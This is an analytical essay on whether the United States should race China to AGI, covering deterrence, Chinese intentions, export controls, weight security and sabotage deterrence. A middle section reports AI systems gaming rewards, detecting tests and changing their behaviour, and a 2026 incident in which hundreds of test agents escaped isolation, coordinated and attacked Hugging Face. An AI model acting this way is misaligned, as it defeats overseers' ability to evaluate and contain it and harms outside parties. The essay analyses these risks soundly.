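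Every part of a disarming attack has to work at once. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate hiding places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one survives. These numbers are invented. Fearon argues that an attacker could not know the real chances, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, but he expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

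Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out a nuclear attack, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country's cities or send them to its ports in underwater vehicles. Fearon notes that Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little other advantages count against nuclear weapons. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not enable either the United States or China to conquer the other. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

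Others think this underestimates superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and others have suggested that it could build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues are more agnostic, saying that people who try to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it properly, even though something hard to conceive of can still be likely.

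Fearon replies to arguments of this kind that if AGI could do anything physics allows, including controlling the minds of a country's leaders, no defence would be possible. He adds that racing would make little sense either, because no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power. This weakens the case for speed, since a nuclear power can survive coming second if AI stays within the limits he expects, and even coming first may not be safe if AI goes far beyond them.

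His argument also has gaps. It applies to countries with well-hidden nuclear forces, so it covers Canada only through its alliance with the United States. It also depends on countries having time to respond to new threats, and an intelligence explosion might shorten that time. But the attacker would face delays too, because, as Fearon stresses, even a brilliant weapon design is useless until factories build it and soldiers learn to use it. A lead of four to eight months is probably too short for that, unless AI speeds up manufacturing as well as research.

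### A race without a finish line

The White House's AI Action Plan says that the United States must win the AI race as it won the space race. Arbel and Tokson respond that the space race had a clear end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, and that the AI race has none. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if officials mean any of these, they should tell the public.

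This is a good objection to Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins", but not to Bessent's shield argument, which doesn't depend on the race having an end. Arbel and Tokson themselves think an American lead is worth having, but not so valuable that it excuses the government from weighing the costs and benefits of AI rules, as it does with rules for medicines and cars.

Abiri argues that anyone who wants to abandon safety rules for speed must show three things: that the lead will last, that the rules slow development significantly, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. On the second condition, he argues that good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. However, much of the research behind that view concerns environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence about frontier AI. A rule requiring six months of testing before release would cause delay. The third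 condition is harder for advocates of speed to meet, because the leading country is also the first exposed to its own models' faults.

### What a race can cost

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in racing to AGI. One is losing, since nothing guarantees that the United States will come first. If American haste persuades China to hurry too, and China then pulls ahead, the United States will face a more capable rival than it would have without the race.

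Another danger is war, because states have sometimes attacked a rival they feared was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

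As in 1914, a mistaken belief about technology could be enough to make war more likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Brundage both warn that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. So a lead that looked decisive would give the country that was behind its strongest reason to attack. A modest lead is less provocative, but it also gives less support to the claim that a country must put speed above everything else.

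The race could also push nuclear powers to hand decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of a nuclear launch, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. In that case, a larger American lead could make a rival's nuclear forces more dangerous.

Their third danger is loss of control. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding results that stand in for what the developers want, and capable systems find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can't tell from good behaviour in training why a system behaves well, and some frontier models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Researchers need time to solve these problems, and a race gives them less. In the earlier illustration, if capability doubled every month, a lab that finished a three-month safety test would already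 have a system eight times as capable as the one it had tested.

Some officials openly accept greater safety risks in exchange for speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about this danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards, citing incident reports from OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how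 the test was scored. OpenAI established its agents' likely role only about a week after the attack ended.

The attack shows that agents can break out of a test and work together against a real company, and that a leading developer can fail to recognise this for days. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking lasting power, or that people could not have stopped them once they knew. The agents were already trying to break into things because they were doing a hacking test. The attack also doesn't prove that rivalry with China was to blame, since a lab without foreign competitors could have made the same mistakes.

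Whether incidents like these could lead to a catastrophe therefore depends on what more capable systems will do, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These are opinions, but the danger is hard to dismiss when so many of the people building the technology take it seriously.

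A national lead offers limited protection against this danger, because the least careful developer may decide the outcome. Suppose ten groups each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 per cent. A careful leader reduces its own share of that risk, but it can remove the rest only by persuading or forcing the others to be careful too.

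Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and use the extra time for safety work, because the plan requires China to wait peacefully while the United States builds a decisive weapon, and requires Washington to care about alignment once it has won.

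## Are the United States and China both racing?

Premise 1 of the speed argument is that rivals will not slow down. Politicians who defend this premise tend to mix up three claims about China: that it wants to lead the world in AI, that it is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that it would not slow down even if the United States did. The premise depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the first two. A country can want to lead in AI much as it wants to lead in car exports, with no plan to reach AGI first. It can also race and still accept a limit that also binds its rival, as the Soviet Union did in 1972 when it and the United States froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers.

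Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a workable test for racing. A government is racing if it avoids anything that slows its own labs and tries to slow its rivals'. In 2025, they did not think such a race had begun.

### What China says and spends

China wants to lead. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

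That translation comes from Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which argues in detail that China is also making a determined bid for AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province offered subsidies to winners of a general AI competition. The central government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown Foundation thinks Chinese leaders treat applications and AGI as two parts of one policy, in which useful products pay for research and win public support. It rejects the common view that Beijing cares about applications instead of AGI.

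Part of this case rests on interpretation. Jamestown Foundation considers a 2018 speech by Xi a blueprint for the effort, but concedes that he did not use the term AGI in it. It calls the capabilities in the AI+ plan "AGI-adjacent". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. A government can want AI agents in every factory and public office without wanting AI that matches people at everything.

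The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which may be why specialists disagree about when Beijing first mentioned AGI as a goal. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, finds it in the 2017 plan and in Politburo discussions in April 2023, but says that AGI is not an official national goal. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan published in March 2026 the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

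Under that plan, officials are to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and infers that the plan's drafters probably don't understand what AGI would mean. But drafters who understood this and doubted AGI was close could have written the same words.

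Company leaders are much more open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and that AI will then develop into a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement", in the translation on Personal Learnings. Zhang Peng, who runs Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), has described a system that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes him to show that DeepSeek is not the only Chinese lab with such aims.

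Chinese AI companies lack the funding to match their ambitions. Zhipu has raised roughly $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. Transformer also finds no sign that the Chinese government is moving to concentrate computing power in a single national effort.

China may be aiming higher than its low spending on AI suggests. Private investment figures leave out the computing centres that the Chinese state builds. American export controls also prevent Chinese labs from buying all the chips they want, so the labs may spend less than they otherwise would.

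China might also try to reach AGI by a different route. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes state support for AI in robots and drones, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. An observer who watches only for giant data centres could miss this effort. But factory robots that learn on the job are useful even if they never lead to AGI, so spending on them is weak evidence of China's ultimate aim.

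### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and reported that most of the government's influential advisers saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In their view, China's leaders mainly want AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

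Rendall and colleagues agree, and add that neither country shows the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes in the chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some of these actors believe the story while others exaggerate the threat, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

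Several of these sources repeat one scholar's judgement. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the Wire China article and the research paper behind much of Transformer's, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him. That doesn't make him wrong, but the sources' agreement isn't independent support for his view. The Wire China article also predates the five-year plan.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that is fairly hawkish on China, takes a middle position. It finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This seems the best reading of the evidence. Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state encourages them but has not made the country's future depend on it.

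China's domestic rules are some evidence that it is not racing, though weaker evidence than defenders of that view suggest. Since August 2023 the government has required companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could sway opinion. A government that put speed above everything else would be unlikely to burden its own companies in this way. But the rules cover public services and exempt internal research, so a Chinese lab can train a far more capable model without waiting for approval. The rules also serve censorship, which the government would want whether or not it was racing.

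Chinese experts disagree about restraint in AI development. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, lists the science minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing general AI institute, as opponents of restraint. He lists as supporters Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024 and raised AI risk at a Central Committee meeting the next month. Brakel took this as a sign that the cautious side was winning, but he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and two years have passed since then.

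### The United States by the same test

The American government wants to lead too, and says so in the title of its AI Action Plan. Whether it is racing to AGI depends on the administration and the officials in question.

Under Biden, some senior officials came to believe that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters, quoted by Transformer, concluded in January 2025 that every move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The October 2022 export controls cut China off from the most advanced chips, which fits the racing test's criterion of slowing a rival. But Biden also issued an executive order that put safety duties on American labs, which does not fit the test well.

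Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but several of his advisers have doubted that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a goal about market share. The administration also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently raced. The tighter chip rules of November 2026 suggest that it is racing.

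The leading U.S. labs say they are trying to build AGI, and they spend accordingly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that there is a race to AGI, but "it is being run between U.S. companies", and that these companies cite China to justify it.

The American position on slowing down is clearer than the Chinese one, because Bessent and Trump have both publicly rejected a pause. A Chinese official who says Washington will not slow down therefore has more direct evidence than an American official who says the same about Beijing.

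### How Washington looks from Beijing

China's reply to Amodei in September 2026 is the closest it has come to rejecting a slowdown. Amodei had called for China to cooperate in slowing AI development worldwide, but also for continued limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking machines. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

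Both replies, as reported, are objections to a package in which China would slow down and also stay behind. Neither is a refusal to slow down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing would ask, if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" China might still reject an equal slowdown, but its objection to an unequal one doesn't show that it would.

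Chinese officials also describe American AI as a threat, in terms similar to those American officials use about China. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, wrote that same week that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. He saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure and accused the United States, without naming it, of using its lead to hold back other countries' innovation. After American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models, China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

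This suspicion weakens the people in China who want more caution. Transformer reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the White House published its plan for "global dominance", a Chinese participant said the document made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that Washington rehearse how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese analyst could cite this as proof of hostile intent, although CNAS doesn't speak for the government.

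### Rivals that governments have misjudged

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch, according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer. The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, though that fear was much better founded.

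German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. By August 1939, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that month Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The German army started a research programme that autumn. But in early 1942 it judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and in June the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave the armaments minister, Albert Speer, no reason to expect one soon. Germany continued a small effort to build a reactor, but the reactor never worked.

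The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, about two months after that meeting. The project cost about $2 billion and employed over 120,000 people at its peak. The Americans did not get strong evidence that there was no German bomb until November 1944, when an Allied intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because it no longer served its original purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

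The original decision to build the bomb was defensible, because Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and a government that would have used such a weapon. It is more troubling that the race continued after Germany had dropped out, at first because nobody knew and later because the project had acquired other purposes.

The "missile gap" was based on weaker evidence. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In 1958, American analysts estimated that it could have 100 long-range missiles by 1959 or 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so when they found few missiles, the US Air Force could argue that the rest were hidden.

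John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from the new Corona satellites had lowered the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was apparently about four, when the United States already had several dozen, so the gap favoured the Americans.

The United States kept building missiles anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. American analysts had overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1958, and their error encouraged an American build-up that helped push the Soviet Union to build a large one.

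Sometimes the fear is justified. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely, and American officials then argued over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme, and two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to renounce the weapon together. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

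Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the Soviet effort in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have continued the work. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a true two-stage weapon in 1955. The Soviet Union would probably not have joined an American pause.

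But being right about Stalin did not mean the United States had to race. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that Washington could have waited for signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up in time, because its stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. So Premise 1 can be true while the case for racing remains weak.

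Three cases can't show how often such fears are right, but they do suggest what evidence to look for. Photographs of launch sites settled the dispute over the missile gap, after Khrushchev's speeches and the size of Soviet industry had been little help.

### Telling a racer from a fast follower

A fast follower lets someone else take the expensive first steps, then copies what works. Much of what Americans cite as proof that China is racing would look the same if China were only following.

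Heavy investment in AI is weak evidence that China is racing to AGI if China would probably invest heavily anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing. Heavy investment is 90 per cent likely if China is racing and 80 per cent likely if it only wants a strong AI industry. Seeing heavy investment should then raise the analyst's estimate to only about 53 per cent.

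A secret national project that took over most of China's best chips would be much stronger evidence that it is racing. Suppose analysts would detect such a project 60 per cent of the time if China were racing, and would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. Starting from an estimate of 50 per cent that China is racing, a report of a project should raise the estimate to 92 per cent, and the absence of a report should lower it to 30. But if China could hide the project well enough to cut the chance of detection to 20 per cent, the absence of a report should lower the estimate only to 46. The argument that China is not racing because nobody has found its Manhattan Project therefore depends on how likely analysts would be to detect one.

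The table lists conduct that would help to separate the two, with what is publicly known about China.

| Conduct | A racer would | A fast follower would | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Concentrate the best chips in one or a few labs | Spread them among many companies and uses | Some local pooling, no known national concentration |
| Publication | Keep its best models and methods secret | Release models widely to win users | Mostly open |
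| New methods | Make huge bets on unproven ones | Wait until a leader shows that they work | Mostly follows, with some bets of its own on robots |
| Safety rules | Exempt frontier labs | Keep rules that protect order and trade | Keeps rules on public services |

How openly China releases its AI models may be the most useful sign of whether it is racing. Xi again praised open-source AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and Chinese lab leaders there reported no government pressure to close their models. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes public reporting that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced domestic models. If Beijing imposed them and also moved its best chips into a few secretive labs, the evidence that China is racing would be much stronger. Export restrictions alone would be ambiguous, because China might only be copying American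 policy.

This conduct doesn't show whether China would accept restraint, because a country that is racing might welcome a pause it could trust, and one that is following might refuse a pause in order to catch up. Whether China is racing or following still affects what an American slowdown would do. If Chinese labs depend on American ones to show which methods work, they will have less to copy when the Americans slow down and will lose some speed, whatever their government intends. They would still narrow the gap until they caught up. After that they would have to fund the expensive first steps themselves, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to do so if it becomes convinced it is in a race.

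## What protects a country besides speed?

Countries have options besides speed for protecting themselves from a rival's AI, although premise 4 of the speed argument is that only speed works. For four years the United States has tried to keep the chips that run AI models out of China. A country can also guard its models against theft, repair its weak points, threaten to sabotage a dangerous foreign project, or make better use of the AI it already has. None of these measures needs a rival's consent, though several need help from allies and companies.

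### Keeping chips from a rival

Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the best come from Nvidia, an American company. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 the Bureau extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips depend on.

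In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began judging each application to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips separately, instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The exporter has to certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result. It can ship China at most half as many of the chips as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test them first.

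A Chinese company can also use chips without owning them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The November 2026 rule targets this trade. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster. Most shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China.

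Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. This is fairly good evidence, since a company gains little by telling investors that it will fall behind. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot AI, the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Zhipu's next model is also late, but the rule can't be the whole explanation, because it had only just taken effect in November, when the model was due.

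ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a third of the computing it can use to train its most advanced models from rented clusters. By the end of 2028, each 10% of those rentals that the rule stops would set China's frontier computing back a little more than a month. The six months in the title therefore depend on stopping roughly half of the rentals.

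That may be optimistic. The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or videos, and the company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Officials will have to judge whether the chips at those sites are used only to recommend videos. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, since Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned amid a scandal over diverted chips.

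Smugglers have evaded the older export controls on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to show that some restricted chips reach Chinese universities and others travel through Southeast Asia. But enforcement can work. 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

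### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues that the controls backfired by pushing China to build its own industry. China's main state chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. Huang makes a similar case. He said Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, in Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026 its share was 34 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*.

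The controls probably sped this up, but they didn't start it, since the first of those funds came eight years before the 2022 rules. Loosening them hasn't reversed it. When the US approved sales of the H200 chip, China in effect blocked imports to protect its own chipmakers. Perhaps Chinese leaders learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American supplies, in which case selling them more chips now comes too late to keep them dependent.

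Chinese firms' growing share of their home market is also weak evidence of how many chips China can make. Mint reports that the bank UBS thinks domestic firms could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Both forecasts could be right if Chinese firms supplied most of a market that was short of chips. Memory is a serious obstacle because only a fifth of the newest type that China's CXMT makes is usable.

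*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production struggles | 2030, if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict: no H200 sales, and firm action on smuggling and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

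Strict controls help the United States in every column, most of all if Chinese production struggles. But if strict controls cause Chinese production to succeed, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with strong production and loose controls with weak production. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so the controls would have gained the United States a few years but no lasting advantage. How much those years are worth depends on whether anything decisive happens in them.

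A lead in computing power also doesn't produce an equal lead in models. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind based on computing alone, but they are only about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, which would be enough to explain the difference. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese labs have stayed close through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it gains from tighter controls, just as Nvidia gains from looser ones.

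Denial can make room for caution. In the earlier formula for a shrinking lead, the rival kept to its old pace. If controls slow it to a fraction *v* of that pace, a leader that starts *L* months ahead and works at a fraction *r* of its own old pace for *T* months ends up with a lead of

*L* + (*r* − *v*)*T*.

If the United States had a six-month lead and developed AI at four-fifths speed for two years while China continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink to 1.2 months. If controls slowed China to nine-tenths speed, the lead would be 3.6 months, and if they slowed China to four-fifths, it would stay at six months. Rhodium Group points out that this is why some people who want American labs to slow down also want the strictest controls.

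Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing a rival as one of the two parts of racing, and a Chinese official has little reason to see it differently. Controls meant to buy time for safety work look the same from China as controls meant to keep it permanently weaker, and Washington has described its controls in both ways.

### Guarding the models

A rival that can't get enough chips has more reason to steal finished models. The main target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

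*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff |
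| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Only the last two levels would offer much protection against a determined Chinese or American intelligence service. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought reaching the fifth would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outside experts to try to steal them.

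A lab can also restrict how fast data leaves its secure network. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabit a second, copying them out takes about 93 days, which gives the lab time to notice the theft.

Security slows researchers somewhat because they can't handle the models as freely. It may be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about staying ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security slows a lab by 5 per cent for a year, setting it back 0.6 months. If it also cuts the chance of losing a six-month lead to theft from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, it preserves 0.9 months of that lead on average.

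No security level stops distillation, because it works through the same product that customers use. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic claims that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. Labs can detect and block suspicious accounts. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that this should slow some updates to Chinese models sooner than the chip rules do.

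In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, though requiring a licence would not have stopped anyone from stealing them. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the framework, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Protecting model weights threatens nobody, so it does little to worsen the security dilemma. But it makes a country's progress harder for outsiders to judge, which could add to a rival's suspicion.

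### Making attacks less harmful

Resilience means reducing the damage an attack can do, whoever carries it out and whichever model they use. In cybersecurity this is mostly dull work, such as installing updates, replacing old equipment, keeping backups offline and making sure a water plant can run by hand. AI can speed up part of this. At the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 68 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

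The gap between those two percentages matters because a flaw that someone has found but not fixed is dangerous. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive AI-written bug reports faster than they can check them. Paying those volunteers might do more for national security than a slightly better model would, and would cost far less.

A lab can help by giving its newest model to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and software maintainers. Of the ways to build resilience, early access depends most on being ahead, since a lab can only share a frontier model if it has one. But the lab also has to hold back general release, and so delay sales, while the defenders work.

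Preventing biological attacks requires different measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies sell made-to-order DNA by post, and an attacker could use it to build a toxin or a virus. Screening compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks the customer's identity. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After the software makers improved their programs, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

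Screening fails if an attacker can find a seller who doesn't do it. The White House's AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy only from companies that screen. That leaves out private buyers and foreign sellers. A country gains something by acting alone, but it gains more if others join. A rival has good reason to join, since an engineered virus would endanger its people too.

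Resilience would not stop an army with much better weapons, and it might not help against a superintelligence. But it does help against criminals, foreign states and a country's own runaway AI systems, and a lead over China cannot protect against all three.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence will either control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals can accept neither outcome, so they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

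If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its power supply or cooling with cyberweapons. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building large data centres far from cities.

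Sabotage is a much weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, because the state that loses a data centre has lost only its investment. Suppose success would be worth *V*, the investment is *I*, and sabotage works with probability *s*. The threat deters a state only if *sI* is greater than (1 − *s*)*V*, which means that *s* has to be greater than

*V*/(*V* + *I*).

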